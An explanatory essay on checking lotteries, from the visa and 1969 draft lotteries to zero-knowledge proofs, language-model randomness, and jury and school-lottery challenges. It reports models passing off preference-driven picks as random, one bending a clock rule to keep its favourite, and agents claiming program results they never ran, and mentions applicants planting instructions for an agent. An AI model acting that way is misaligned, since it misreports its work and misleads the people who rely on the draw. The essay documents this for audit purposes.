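### Tests that would have caught the error

If entries arrive evenly over 30 days, two days should supply about 7 percent of the winners (2/30). The comparison still works if entries are somewhat uneven. *Visa Lottery Halted by Computer Glitch* (Nextgov, 2011) reports that David Donahue, a senior visa official, said large numbers had come in every day. The department also had the date of each entry, so it could have compared winners with entries day by day.

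A fair draw of 100,000 winners would have selected about 6,700 from the first two days, rarely varying by more than 160 through chance. The faulty program selected about 98,000 from those days. An official could have discovered this without a computer by looking up the entry dates of five winners. All five would come from the first two days about nine times in ten with the faulty program, but only about once in 760,000 times in a fair draw if entries arrived evenly.

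Running the program twice with different seeds would have been an even easier check. Two fair draws share very few winners when the odds of winning are 1 in 150, but the faulty program would have picked the same people both times. For the same reason, a checker who reran it in good faith would have got exactly the announced winners and wrongly confirmed the result.

### The 1969 draft lottery

The 1969 draft lottery also favoured some dates over others, but its fault was physical, so nobody could recompute the draw. On 1 December the Selective Service System, the agency in charge of conscription, drew 366 capsules from a glass bowl on live television. Each capsule held a date, and men born on the first date drawn would be called up first. During 1970 the agency reached the 195th date drawn.

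*Randomization and Social Affairs* (Fienberg, 1971) quotes a newspaper account of the preparations, which the officer in charge had confirmed was basically correct. Two officers put the January capsules into a wooden box and pushed them to one side with a cardboard divider. They poured in the February capsules, pushed the two groups together, and continued month by month. The January capsules were therefore mixed this way 11 times and the December capsules once. One officer shook the box and carried it up three flights of stairs. Later the officers poured the capsules into the bowl, where nobody stirred them, and the people drawing mostly took capsules from the top.

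*How Does a Statistician Raise an Army?* (Johnson, Dawes and Conley, 2019) gives the average draft number for each month. A low number meant an early call-up.

| Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug | Sep | Oct | Nov | Dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 201 | 203 | 226 | 204 | 208 | 196 | 182 | 174 | 157 | 183 | 149 | 122 |

In a fair draw, the numbers for each month should average about 183.5. The average for a 31-day month would differ from that by more than 36 about one time in 20, and December's average was 62 below it.

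Starr (1997), in *Nonrandom Risk*, describes a simpler test, which divides the year in half and counts how many of the 183 lowest numbers went to each half. A fair draw should give each half about 91 or 92. The first half got 74 and the second got 109, a gap that chance would produce less than once in 2,000 draws. A test that uses every date separately gives stronger evidence, because chance would produce a result that extreme less than once in 20,000 draws.

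The agency had already had a warning from its 1940 lottery, when officials emptied boxes of about 100 roughly consecutive numbers into the same kind of bowl and stirred them with a paddle that witnesses thought was too short. Two professors at the University of Chicago noticed that no number between 300 and 600 came up in the first 2,400 draws, which had a chance of less than 1 in 10^41 in a fair draw. The agency's director conceded at the time that the stirring had not mixed the capsules completely.

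In 1969 the White House learned of the problem within two weeks. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, passed a memorandum about it to President Nixon, whose staff wrote that he was "disturbed". According to EBSCO's *Draft lottery (1969)*, White House officials still denied the statisticians' criticism when it became public in January, and courts later ruled that the process had been fair. So the draft result stood, even though the men with unlucky dates faced a war. The department did void the visa result, but that case was easier to prove because officials could find the error in the program rather than infer it from the numbers.

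For the next lottery, in July 1970, the agency took advice from John Tukey, a statistician at Princeton. He used coins to explain why it helps to combine sources of chance. If the result depends on whether two coins match, it is fair as long as one coin is fair, even if the other has two heads. The agency put dates in one rotating drum and numbers in another, then drew from both to pair each date with a number. It loaded both drums in orders taken from tables of random numbers, an idea that probably came from a graduate student, Jonathan Still. Officials also tested how long the drums took to mix black and white capsules.

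When Starr applied the half-year test to the new draw, the lower numbers split 94 to 88. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about half the time. This is reassuring, but weaker evidence than the design of the draw. Randomness lies in what people know about the process. As Tukey wrote in testimony he drafted for the Senate but apparently never gave, "Randomness does not lie in the appearance of a single result."

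### How many draws a test needs

The errors in the visa and draft lotteries were large and affected many people at once. Smaller errors can be very hard to detect. Suppose a person's stated chance of winning is 10 percent but her real chance is 12 percent. A checker counts her wins and flags the lottery if her win rate is so far from 10 percent that a correct lottery would produce a gap that large only 5 percent of the time. To have an 80 percent probability of catching the error, the checker needs about 1,850 independent draws. Over that many draws, she would win about 185 times if her chance were really 10 percent and about 222 times at 12 percent, and the checker would flag a count above 210.

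| Real chance, when the stated chance is 10% | Independent draws needed |
|---|---|
| 11% | 7,250 |
| 12% | 1,850 |
| 15% | 320 |
| 20% | 90 |

An annual lottery would take 1,850 years to produce that much evidence about one person. Evidence about a group accumulates much faster, because one large draw gives a result for every member of the group. If 1,850 applicants from one district entered the same large lottery, a single draw would be nearly enough to show that the district's odds were 12 percent.

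A checker can also detect a large bias in court assignments quickly. If a litigant should get a certain judge in 20 percent of cases but gets her in 40 percent, about 36 cases are enough to detect the bias. But corruption is unlikely to be spread so evenly. If someone bribes the clerk to assign that judge in one case out of every hundred and the rest are assigned honestly, her share of all cases rises from 20 to 20.8 percent, and a checker who looks only at the totals needs about 20,000 cases to detect it.

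An official who rigs one draw for one person leaves no statistical trace, because that person could have won honestly. A longer record of other people's draws doesn't help. Only evidence about the list, the program and the seed can expose this fraud.

### Searching for patterns afterwards

A checker who looks at enough features of an honest result will find something strange. If she tests 20 unrelated features, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 percent.

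In the 1969 draft lottery, officials also drew the letters of the alphabet to decide the order among men who shared a birthday. Starr points out that only three of the first 13 letters drawn came from the first half of the alphabet, and leaves students to decide whether this matters. A fair draw would produce a split at least this uneven, in either direction, about 1.7 percent of the time. But someone could as easily have noticed a shortage of vowels, or of letters in odd-numbered positions in the alphabet. If there were 20 independent patterns of this kind to notice, a fair draw would show at least one as unusual about 29 percent of the time.

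The alphabet result is still some evidence. If officials loaded the letters in order and mixed them as badly as the dates, late letters should have come out first, and they did. A pattern is much more convincing if a known fault in the procedure predicts it, and also more convincing if it appears again in a later draw that the checker did not use to find it.

The visa pattern was not a coincidence, even though applicants noticed it only after the results came out. Its probability was so small that chance could not plausibly have produced 98,000 winners from two ordinary days, even if applicants had searched through a million patterns.

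An authority can avoid most of these arguments by publishing its tests before the draw. It might compare winners with entrants by date of entry, position in the file, district, age and first letter of surname. If each test has a 1 percent chance of failing an honest draw, the chance that an honest draw fails any of the five is at most 5 percent. The authority should also promise not to draw again just because a test fails, since an official could otherwise choose tests likely to give him a second draw. If a test fails, the authority should investigate the program and the list.

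### Checking a draw when the names are secret

Recomputing a draw requires the list of entrants, which sometimes has to stay private. Applicants for a US visa, for example, may not want their neighbours or governments to know that they applied. Replacing names with codes is a poor solution on its own. Kroll and colleagues observe in *Accountable Algorithms* that the department running the draw could wait for the result and then assign the winning codes to people it favoured. It could also add codes that belonged to nobody.

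Their alternative uses three commitments: to the authority's decision rule (A), the data it used (B) and the outcome (C). The commitments alone do not show that applying the rule to the data gives the outcome. To show this, the authority adds a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a checker verify that a statement about hidden data is true without learning anything else.

A small example shows how this can work. Suppose the department has sealed each applicant's record in a digital envelope, then made a second row of envelopes holding the same records in shuffled order. It wants to prove that nobody has joined or left the list, without showing which envelopes match.

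1. The department makes a third row, with the records sealed afresh and shuffled again.
2. A checker tosses a coin.
3. If it lands heads, the department shows how the first row matches the third. If it lands tails, it shows how the third matches the second. With suitable commitments, it can prove that two envelopes hold the same record without opening them.

If the department has put someone in the second row who isn't in the first, the third row can't match both, so the department fails at least half the time. After 20 rounds, each with a new third row, a cheating department has less than one chance in a million of passing them all. The checker sees only one of the two matches in each round, so she never learns how the first row corresponds to the second. More advanced proofs can cover the whole calculation of a lottery. They can also use a hash in place of the checker's coin, so that anyone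 can check the proof later.

Kroll and colleagues propose rebuilding the diversity visa lottery along these lines.

1. Well before the draw, the State Department publishes a commitment to its program in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.
2. It commits to every item of data in the applications that the program will use.
3. It obtains a seed that it cannot control, by mixing several sources.
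4. It draws the winners and publishes a proof that the committed program, applied to the committed data, produces the announced result.
5. If someone disputes the result, a court or auditor can order the department to open the commitments, and can check that the program does what the statute requires.

The proposal would also protect winners. Someone whose neighbours suspect her of working for the US government could point to public evidence that the draw picked her by chance.

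The list of applicants is the weakest part, because the department could enter invented applicants and, if one of them won, give the place to anyone it liked. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest borrowing methods from verifiable voting, where officials have to prove that there are no extra ballots.

The proof alone would not have prevented the 2012 failure. If the department had committed to the faulty program, it could have truthfully proved that this program produced the winners. Somebody would still have had to read or test the program. But the same kind of proof can cover the tests. The department could prove that each day's share of the winners was close to its share of the entries, without publishing any applications.

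### Use and cost

Few governments have much experience with such proofs, and no visa, school or jury lottery is known to use them. The diversity visa, for which Kroll and colleagues designed their system, is suspended. Elections have come closer to using them. In 2011 Takoma Park, Maryland, used a voting system that let outsiders check the count, and the election's organisers recorded commitments to election data on Bitcoin's blockchain.

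Virza (2017), in *On deploying succinct zero-knowledge proofs*, called the practical impact of these proofs "modest at best". He thought this was partly because it is often cheaper to find a third party everyone trusts. Making a proof can take far more computing than the calculation it covers, although checking it can be quick. Someone also has to translate the lottery's rules into a form the proof system can handle, and a mistake in that translation could make the proof worthless.

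More recent designs suggest that size is no longer the main obstacle. *An Auditable and Trusted Lottery System in the Cloud* (January 2026) describes a working prototype for commercial lotteries and reports that it could handle tens of millions of bets per round while using only a small fraction of a blockchain's capacity. For comparison, the diversity visa lottery had about 15 million entries. But a bet is a simpler record than a visa application, and the tests measured the system's performance, not whether players or regulators could use it. Ferreira and colleagues' lottery platform avoids much of the difficulty by making all its inputs public, which a visa lottery can't do.

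*Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* proposes a system in which a government could prove that its secret records obey a secret rule, and could not backdate those records. Most lotteries don't need this much, but a tax authority might want something similar if publishing its audit odds would help evaders. But the public would know only that the authority had followed some rule, and would have to rely on a court or a legislature to judge whether the rule was fair.

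For most public lotteries, an independent inspector is a better choice than a zero-knowledge proof. She receives the full list in confidence, checks its fingerprint against the published one, and recomputes the draw with her own program. An ordinary laptop can hash and sort 15 million entries in minutes, so most of the cost is paying for her time. She can also phone a sample of the applicants to check that they exist, which no proof about the file can show. Zero-knowledge proofs are worth using mainly when the people affected would not trust any inspector the authority might appoint. Many diversity visa applicants are probably in that position, since they live abroad and some already distrust the draw.

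## When a language model or trained classifier supplies the chance

Someone can paste a list of names into a chatbot and ask it to pick three at random, much as Whiteside County planned to use ChatGPT in choosing jurors. Each name's chance of being picked may be very different from the chance requested, even though the reply looks like a lottery result.

A language model writes text in pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each new token, the model computes a probability for every token it knows, and ordinary software then picks one at random according to those probabilities. The reply therefore depends partly on chance, but the probabilities come from the model's training and need not match those the user asks for.

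In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) asked small models to pick a digit from 0 to 9 with equal probability, and recorded the probability of each digit as the first token. One model, OLMo3-7B-Think, gave the digit 3 a probability of 69.4 percent and the digit 1 only 0.02 percent. If the digits stood for ten applicants, applicant 3 would win about seven draws in ten and applicant 1 about one in 5,000. The base model, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions and reason, gave every digit a probability between 5.7 and 13.6 percent. The later training therefore seems to cause much of the bias.

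Users can often flatten the probabilities by raising a setting called temperature. At temperature *T*, the software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. With *T* = 2, applicant 3's chance would fall to about 40 percent and applicant 1's would rise to about 0.7 percent, still far from 10 percent each. Gu and colleagues tried temperatures as high as 10, but the answers still failed statistical tests, and many were no longer in a usable form.

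### Tests of models asked to choose at random

Larger models fail too. Gu and colleagues told several Gemini models to act as a security patrol and inspect one of four servers, each with equal probability, so that an attacker could not predict the choice. In 1,024 separate requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose server C 70.0 percent of the time, B 29.7 percent, A 0.2 percent and D 0.1 percent. An attacker who noticed this could attack D and succeed 99.9 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent against a fair draw. If a tax authority selected audits this way, some taxpayers could be almost certain that nobody would check them.

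The order of the options affects which one a model picks, as does their content. When Gu and colleagues listed five commands as left, right, up, down and fire, the model they tested favoured "up". When they moved "up" and "down" to the front, the model favoured "left" and "right".

In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 15 probability distributions. They made 1,000 separate requests for each distribution, and 10 of the 11 models failed on all 15. One task was to answer 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise. Six models were about as far off as if they had answered 1 every time. Models did somewhat better when they wrote 1,000 numbers in one reply, since they could balance later numbers against earlier ones, but a lottery usually needs a single result.

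Stating quotas in the prompt did not work either. Zhao and colleagues gave six models census proportions to follow when describing imaginary people. GPT-4o described no Hispanic people, although the target was 20 percent, and 97 percent of the people Llama 4 Scout described were women.

A lottery often needs a whole list in random order, which seems especially hard for language models to produce. *UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam et al., 2026) tested models on 448 sampling tasks, including shuffling lists of up to five items. A model passed a task if 100 of its answers were not wildly inconsistent with the correct distribution. No model passed more than 40 percent of the tasks. GPT-5.4 passed about 15 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 5 percent. Several models that did well overall passed none of the shuffling tasks.

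The strongest models of late 2026 are newer than any in these experiments and may produce better odds. An authority could test this with a few thousand requests, preferably using its own prompt, because small changes in wording can change the odds. It would have to repeat the test whenever the supplier changed the model.

### Ways to improve the odds

The most reliable improvement is to give the model a random number generated outside it. In one of Gu and colleagues' examples, the prompt supplied the number 0.639 and a list of seven colours. The model divided the range from 0 to 1 into seven equal parts and correctly picked the fifth colour. Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, passed the statistical test when given random numbers this way. The model only has to do arithmetic, which a short program could do without mistakes.

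Models can also imitate a pseudorandom generator if the prompt contains its code and a seed. Without running the code, Gemini 2.5 Pro worked out the correct digit 94.3 percent of the time. At that rate, it would name the wrong winner in about one in 18 draws among ten people. When Gu and colleagues asked models to invent the seed too, the bias returned because the models favoured certain seeds.

*Flipping Against All Odds* (Xiao, Zenn and colleagues, 2025) adapts rejection sampling, an older statistical method, to correct language models' biased coin tosses. Suppose the user wants heads 80 percent of the time. The prompt supplies the result of a fair toss, and the model accepts or rejects it. If the model rejects the toss, the process starts again with a new one. The model should accept every head and a quarter of the tails. Out of 1,000 tosses, it would then accept about 500 heads and 125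 tails, which is 80 percent heads.

Xiao and colleagues tested four models on 101 odds, from 0 to 100 percent, with 100 requests for each. When Llama 3.1 70B tossed the coin directly, its results were off by an average of about 20 percentage points. The new method reduced this to 6 points. Even a perfect coin would be off by about 3 points in a test of that size, so the method removed most of the bias. But if the user wants a fair coin, the correct rule is to accept every toss, so the model adds nothing to the toss it receives.

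Other changes to the prompt were less dependable. The same model's error halved when the prompt stated the probability of both outcomes instead of just one, but the best wording varied by model. Longer reasoning did not consistently help.

Guo, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models*, wanted a sampling method that needs no outside randomness. An earlier technique, *String Seed of Thought* (2025), has the model write a random-looking string and use it to make its choice. Guo and colleagues found these strings are far from random. One model used only 29 of the 95 available characters, and another often began its strings with the same eight characters.

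In their method, the model writes two strings, shuffles each, and compares them position by position. It writes 1 where the first string's character has the higher code number and 0 elsewhere. For example, the shuffled strings K7mP and a9Bx give 0010, which is 2 in binary. Dividing 2 by 16, the number of possible results, gives 0.125. This is in the first quarter of the range from 0 to 1, so it selects the first of four applicants. If the model favours certain characters in both strings, the two preferences largely cancel out.

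In 24 of 25 combinations of model and distribution, this method came closer to the target than asking directly or using one string. A simplified version also helped a small model spread the correct answers to multiple-choice questions almost evenly over four positions. Before that, the model had put 64 percent of them in position C. But Guo and colleagues warn that the method is not cryptographically secure, that someone with enough access could predict the strings, and that nobody should use it where money is directly at stake. Decisions about visas and school places surely require at least as much caution.

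### Why good odds do not make an auditable draw

Even if a model gave every applicant the right chance, the user could repeat the draw and show only the last conversation. This requires no programming, because a chat program lets the user request another reply with one click. With a biased model, one attempt may be enough. If Gemini 3.1 Pro treated applicants as it treated the servers, an official could raise a favourite's chance from 25 to 70 percent by putting him third in a list of four.

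A model that sees the names may also favour some of them. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, gave five small, older models pairs of first names and asked which best fitted a sentence. Depending on the model, they were 2.5 to 22 times as likely to choose the first name listed as the second. Order had a larger effect than the gender, age, popularity or race associated with the names. *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (2026) reports smaller effects when models chose among five physicians, each of whom would be picked 20 percent of the time in an even split. The models picked doctors with female names 2.5 percentage points more often than those with male names.

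Both experiments called for a suitable choice, not a random one, so they cannot show how much names would affect a random draw. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) comes closer, because it includes pairs of equally qualified candidates and lets the models decline to choose. Most models still chose one candidate more than 10 percent of the time when they had demographic information, and they wrongly preferred White men less often than they did members of other groups. An employer who used these choices to break ties would not be giving equally qualified candidates equal chances.

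In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) had models score 100 leisure activities from 0 to 100 by how much they preferred each one. In separate conversations, the researchers described a group of friends who could not agree between two activities and asked the model to pick one "completely at random". With GPT-5.5, the correlation between an activity's score and how often the model picked it was 0.82, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

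Access to a clock reduced the correlation only to 0.53, although the model used the clock every time. It often read the time first and then decided which times would select which activity. Claude Opus 4.7 did the same when choosing between a mountain hike and a nightclub, which it had scored at 73 and 20.5. In one reply, an even number meant the hike. In another, where that rule would have selected the nightclub, the model used a different rule and selected the hike again. A coin-toss tool cut GPT-5.5's correlation to 0.14, probably because heads obviously means the first option.

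Betley and colleagues acknowledge that the scores may partly reflect what the model treats as good for the users rather than its own preferences. Either way, the choice was not random, though the replies mostly presented it as random. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no bias at their highest reasoning setting, but a user who sees one reply can't tell whether it came from a biased model.

Having a model write and run code is better than asking it to choose directly, but code can fail too. When Gu and colleagues let Gemini models write and run programs, the programs called a standard random function and usually set no seed. The system that ran them apparently started from the same state each time, so the results were identical. Anyone who knew this could have put a favourite in the winning position. Telling the model to take the seed from the clock solved the problem for Gemini 3 Pro, but Gemini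 2.5 did not always follow the instruction. Even with a clock seed, an operator can influence the result by choosing when to run the program.

A reply may also describe a draw that never took place. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) found real conversations in which a chatbot presented invented output as the result of running code. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) examined 13 agents, language models that can operate other programs. Depending on the model, they reported results from a program without running anything in 0 to 42.5 percent of cases. The main cause was the surrounding software, which let an agent write a request to a program and a final answer at the same time, then accepted the answer without running the program. The models tested were mostly older ones, and better software would prevent many of the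 errors, but the range is wide enough that an agent's own account should not count as evidence that a draw took place.

### Chance that nobody declared

Chance also affects decisions that nobody thinks of as a lottery. If an employer runs the same application through the same model twice, the applicant may pass once and fail once.

One cause is the random choice of tokens. Setting the temperature to zero makes the software always take the most likely token, but the output may still vary. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026), a paper on removing personal details from medical notes, explains why results varied at that setting. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Graphics chips may change the order from run to run, and a cloud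 service may send the same request to different kinds of hardware. If two tokens are almost equally likely, the small difference can change which one the model picks, and all the text that follows may change too.

Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on hiring in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* by having four models score 572 CVs in seven identical runs. Two were language models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol. The other two, JEV and Laya, were decision models, which choose among fixed answers and write no text. The first column of figures shows how often a CV's "fit" or "not fit" label differed from its usual label. The second shows how many of the five candidates with the best average scores were missing from a typical run's top five.

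| Model | Unusual labels | Missing from the top five |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 5.6% | 29.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.7% | 18.3% |
| JEV | 0.7% | 2.9% |
| Laya | 0% | 0% |

With GPT-6.1 Sol, about one shortlist place in five went to a different candidate on a typical run. The shortlists changed much more than the labels because candidates near the cut-off had very similar scores, and the language models' coarse scales often produced ties. The employer could not reduce the variation by lowering the temperature, because these models accept only the default temperature when reasoning is on.

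The variation can also hide discrimination. Ul Haq and colleagues changed the gender, ethnicity or origin shown on a CV and checked whether the candidate stayed in the top five. For the two language models, these changes altered the shortlists about as much as rerunning the unchanged CVs did, and sometimes less. An auditor who compared one run with another could easily confuse bias with noise.

Other measurements also show that decision models are steadier than language models. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) sent 50 comparisons twice to each of five decision models. Four made the same choice both times on every comparison, and the fifth did so on 96 percent of them. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), JEV changed 2.9 percent of its verdicts on one set of answers over five passes, always where its estimated probability was close to 50 percent. A language model that judged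 82 items twice gave the same verdict both times on 71.

A consistent model can still be unfair. Laya gave identical results on every run, but adding a name to a CV pushed between 16 and 24 percent of its top-five candidates out of the top five, which repeating the run would not have revealed.

Training a classifier involves chance too. The developer usually starts from random internal values and shows the program its examples in random order. The finished classifier may give an applicant the same answer every time, even if another random start would have led to a different answer. *MARO* (2026), a paper on question answering, cites research on how much random seeds affect benchmark scores. But a developer can't tell from these scores how many people's results would change. To find out, the developer would have to train the classifier many times with different seeds and compare its decisions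 about each person.

### How this differs from a lottery

The unstable shortlists resemble a partial lottery in that chance matters mostly near the cut-off. But in a partial lottery the authority chooses the odds and can defend them, whereas here the odds depend on rounding, ties and the wording of a prompt, and two equally good candidates may have very different chances. Nobody has told the applicants that chance plays a part. The employer may not know it either, and an employer that does know can run the model again whenever it dislikes the shortlist.

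Even when identical requests can produce different results, an auditor can use a complete log to prove what the model produced and what the employer did with it. *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (2026) therefore goes too far in arguing that any such variation makes later audits unreliable. Variation does limit an audit, because the auditor can't confirm the result by repeating the request or tell from one logged run how likely a different result was.

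An employer could turn the hidden chance into a real lottery. It would fix the model, the prompt and the number of runs in advance, score every applicant in, say, seven runs, and accept those who make the shortlist every time. An outside draw would then choose among those who make it only sometimes. This resembles Jain and colleagues' lottery among people on whom 11 models disagreed. The employer would have to test separately for bias that appears in all seven runs, because the draw would not remove it.

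### A procedure for an agent that must draw lots

A language model can help prepare for a draw, for example by finding likely duplicates or putting addresses into a standard form, but it should not choose the winners. Suppose a council uses an agent to manage 40 applications for six allotments. The following procedure prevents the model from choosing who gets one.

1. The council fixes the rules, as for any other draw. The agent prepares the list, and a member of staff approves every deletion or merger. Staff should be alert to applicants who write instructions to the agent in a free-text box.
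2. Staff freeze the list, give each applicant a code, and publish the list's fingerprint, the draw's reference number and the future public source of the seed.
3. A small, fixed program makes the draw. The agent may start it but can't edit it, write a replacement or supply the seed. The program takes the seed from the announced source and refuses any list whose fingerprint does not match.
4. The program accepts each reference number once. If the agent asks again, it gets the first result.
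5. The program, not the agent, writes the log. The log contains the frozen list, the rule, the program's version, the seed and its source, the time, the result and every failed attempt. The agent can't change or delete entries.
6. The council's website copies the winning codes directly from the log. *PEN-STACK* (2026), a system for genetic engineering, uses the same precaution, copying every number it reports from the output of a checked program so that the model has no chance to invent one.
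7. Someone outside the council recomputes the result.

Gu and colleagues suggest giving models a random number service that keeps its state between requests. That would prevent the repeated results they saw, but the council would still need the published list, the outside seed and the log.

### What an auditor should ask

Gurram checked the agents' answers against records of which programs ran, their inputs and their outputs. An auditor can do the same when an agent reports that it has drawn lots.

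| Question | Good evidence | Not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Did a draw take place? | The drawing program's own log, preferably with a digital signature | The agent's statement, or code shown in its reply |
| Which list did the program use? | A fingerprint in the log that matches the one published earlier | A list of names in the conversation |
| Who fixed the rule, and when? | A dated notice from before the seed existed | An explanation the agent wrote after the draw |
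| Where did the seed come from? | A public value that the auditor can look up | A number the model made up, or an unrecorded clock time |
| How many draws were there? | The program's complete record of requests, including failures | One saved conversation |
| Are these the right winners? | The same result from the auditor's own program | A second agent's opinion that the result looks random |

The number of draws is the hardest to establish, because the council could have deleted conversations or used another account. If a chatbot chose the winners itself, no transcript can prove how many draws the council ran. Extra conversations cannot change the result if it depends entirely on a seed published after the list and rule were final.

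## Challenging a result and choosing the remedy

An audit can show that a draw went wrong, but someone still has to complain, prove the error and ask for a remedy. What they must prove depends on which part of the lottery they challenge.

| Complaint | Evidence needed | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff wrongly found me ineligible | The written rule, her own documents, and the recorded reason for removing her | The applicant and the authority |
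| I was not on the list | The frozen file with its fingerprint, and proof that she applied in time | The authority, though she should have a receipt |
| My odds were lower than announced | The entries and places in each group, or the results of many people like her | The authority, or applicants who pool their results |
| Someone chose the seed | The dated notice naming its source, the published value, and a log of every run | The authority and the outside source |
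| The program picked the wrong winners | The list, rule, program and seed | Anyone, if the authority published them |
| Chance should not decide this | The law, and the authority's reasons for using a lottery | The public record |

An applicant who recomputes the draw and finds that she should have won has lost a place, while one whom staff left off the list has usually lost only a chance at a place, which affects what she can fairly ask for. Objecting to the use of chance itself rarely helps an applicant, because a court that agreed would end the lottery without awarding her anything. Whoever sues must also be entitled to do so, and the law firm in the 2027 diversity visa dispute probably was not.

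### The tests for American juries

US jury law has unusually detailed rules for such challenges. The Jury Selection and Service Act of 1968 requires federal courts to follow a written plan for selecting jurors at random from a fair cross-section of the community. Anyone preparing a challenge may inspect and copy the selection records. In *Test v. United States* (1975), the Supreme Court treated this right as almost unqualified, so a defendant doesn't have to show beforehand that he will find anything to support the challenge.

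The deadline is much tighter. Under the U.S. Code section *Challenging compliance with selection procedures*, a criminal defendant must object before juror questioning begins or within seven days after he discovered the problem, or could have with diligence, whichever is earlier. Courts insist on strict compliance, according to *United States v. Mullins*.

He must also show a "substantial failure to comply" with the Act. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire has said that the violation must subvert the Act's underlying principles, and that even several technical deviations are not enough. Posting summonses a day late is a technical error, but using a program that leaves out a whole city defeats random selection from the community, even if nobody intended it.

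Defendants in state and federal courts can also rely on the Constitution. In *Duren v. Missouri* (1979), the Supreme Court set out what a defendant has to show:

1. The missing people belong to a distinctive group in the community.
2. The group's share of jury pools is unreasonably low compared with its share of the community.
3. Something built into the selection process causes the shortfall, which the court called systematic exclusion.

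The state must then show that the practice serves a significant interest. In Duren's county, women were 54 percent of adults but only about 15 percent of jury panels, largely because any woman could decline to serve.

This test does not require intent to exclude the group, so an accidental error can violate the Constitution if it affects one draw after another. But the error must affect a distinctive group. If a program dropped everyone born in October, those people would have no chance of serving, yet juries would look much the same and a claim under *Duren* would fail.

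Courts disagree about how to measure a group's shortfall in a pool. If a group makes up 8 percent of adults and 5 percent of the pool, the gap is 3 percentage points, but the group has 37.5 percent fewer places than its share of adults would give it. Some courts have required a gap of more than 10 points to find a violation, a test this group could not meet even if it were missing from the pool entirely.

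### Two challenges from one county

The software error in Kent County, Michigan, led to a successful challenge. Midpage (2015), a case summary, explains that the program sampled only the first 118,169 records in a file sorted by zip code. People in those records had almost four times the chance of being selected that they should have had, and everyone else had none.

A jury convicted Antonio Garcia-Dorantes of second-degree murder and assault in September 2001. A newspaper exposed the error ten months later, and he raised it on appeal. Michigan's courts rejected the claim because he had not objected at trial, according to Justia's *Garcia-Dorantes v. Warren* (2015).

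A federal district court excused the delay. It also found that he had been harmed, because the trial had depended on intent and self-defence, witnesses' memories were imprecise, and intoxication had played a significant part, so another jury might well have reached a different verdict. The court granted conditional relief, which normally means the state must retry the prisoner or release him, and the appeals court upheld the decision in 2015.

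The same error did not give every prisoner an equal chance of relief. In *Ambrose v. Booker*, which concerned what Judge Rogers called an "unintentional computer glitch", the appeals court required prisoners who had not objected at trial to show that the glitch had actually harmed them. Someone convicted on overwhelming evidence would struggle to show this harm, even though his jury came from the same defective list.

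An earlier challenge from Kent County failed. In 1993, an all-white jury convicted Diapolis Smith, who is Black, of a killing. Black residents then made up just over 7 percent of those eligible for jury service. The county filled the local district court's juries first and sent the remaining people to the circuit court, where Smith was tried. Courthouse News reports that the Supreme Court accepted that Black people were under-represented but found no systematic exclusion. Smith could not show that the order of assignment had caused the shortfall. It is easier to prove that a software error caused one, because an expert can compare the full list with the names the program used.

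Inspecting the written plan may not be enough. In *United States v. Smith*, which concerned a 2021 federal trial in Washington, DC, Judge Howell acknowledged in a footnote that the public plan omitted some practices, including how staff kept the list up to date. The court had to learn about them from the clerk's office and an outside vendor. Howell found that Black residents were under-represented, at least during the pandemic, but denied the challenge. Only 697 of the 1,837 people summoned for the relevant two weeks had returned their questionnaires, so the under-representation could have had causes other than a faulty list.

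### New York's school lottery numbers

New York City parents had no comparable right to inspect a whole draw, so they reconstructed one from their own children's results. In 2021 the city's Department of Education moved all middle schools and some selective high schools towards admission by lottery, after the pandemic disrupted tests and grades. Nearly 5,000 high school applicants, or 7 percent, got none of their 12 choices that year. Amélie Marian, a computer scientist at Rutgers University, wrote in *More on NYC school choice lotteries* (2022) that a random number designed to break ties had become the main deciding factor.

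At first the department would not give families their numbers. Marian recounts in *Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability through Crowdsourcing* (2023) that it told them the numbers were long strings of digits and letters they could not understand. Parents organised requests under New York State's Freedom of Information Law, and the department agreed to release the numbers by email after the spring 2021 match. In 2022 it put them on the admissions website, but only a week before applications were due. According to *Making school choice lotteries transparent* (2025), the policy of revealing numbers before families rank schools began in the 2022–23 season.

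The strings were easier to read than the department had suggested. One began "6b". The digits run from 0 to 9 and then from a to f, so b stands for 11 and "6b" is 107 (6 × 16 + 11). The first two characters can take 256 values, and 107 of them are lower than "6b". Lower numbers are better, so about 42 percent of applicants should have a better number than this child. An applicant's rank within a single school varies a little more. At a school with 600 applicants, a number beginning "3a" should be at about the 23rd percentile, and in 80 percent of Marian's simulations it fell between the 21st and the 25th.

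A family also needs to know how good a number had to be for admission. Marian asked parents for the first two characters of their child's number, the priority group, the school that accepted the child, and the schools the family had ranked higher. Suppose a child with "4c" got into a school, and another child in the same group with "52" was rejected by that school and by every school she preferred to it. The cut-off must lie between those two numbers, about 30 to 32 percent of the way through the applicants.

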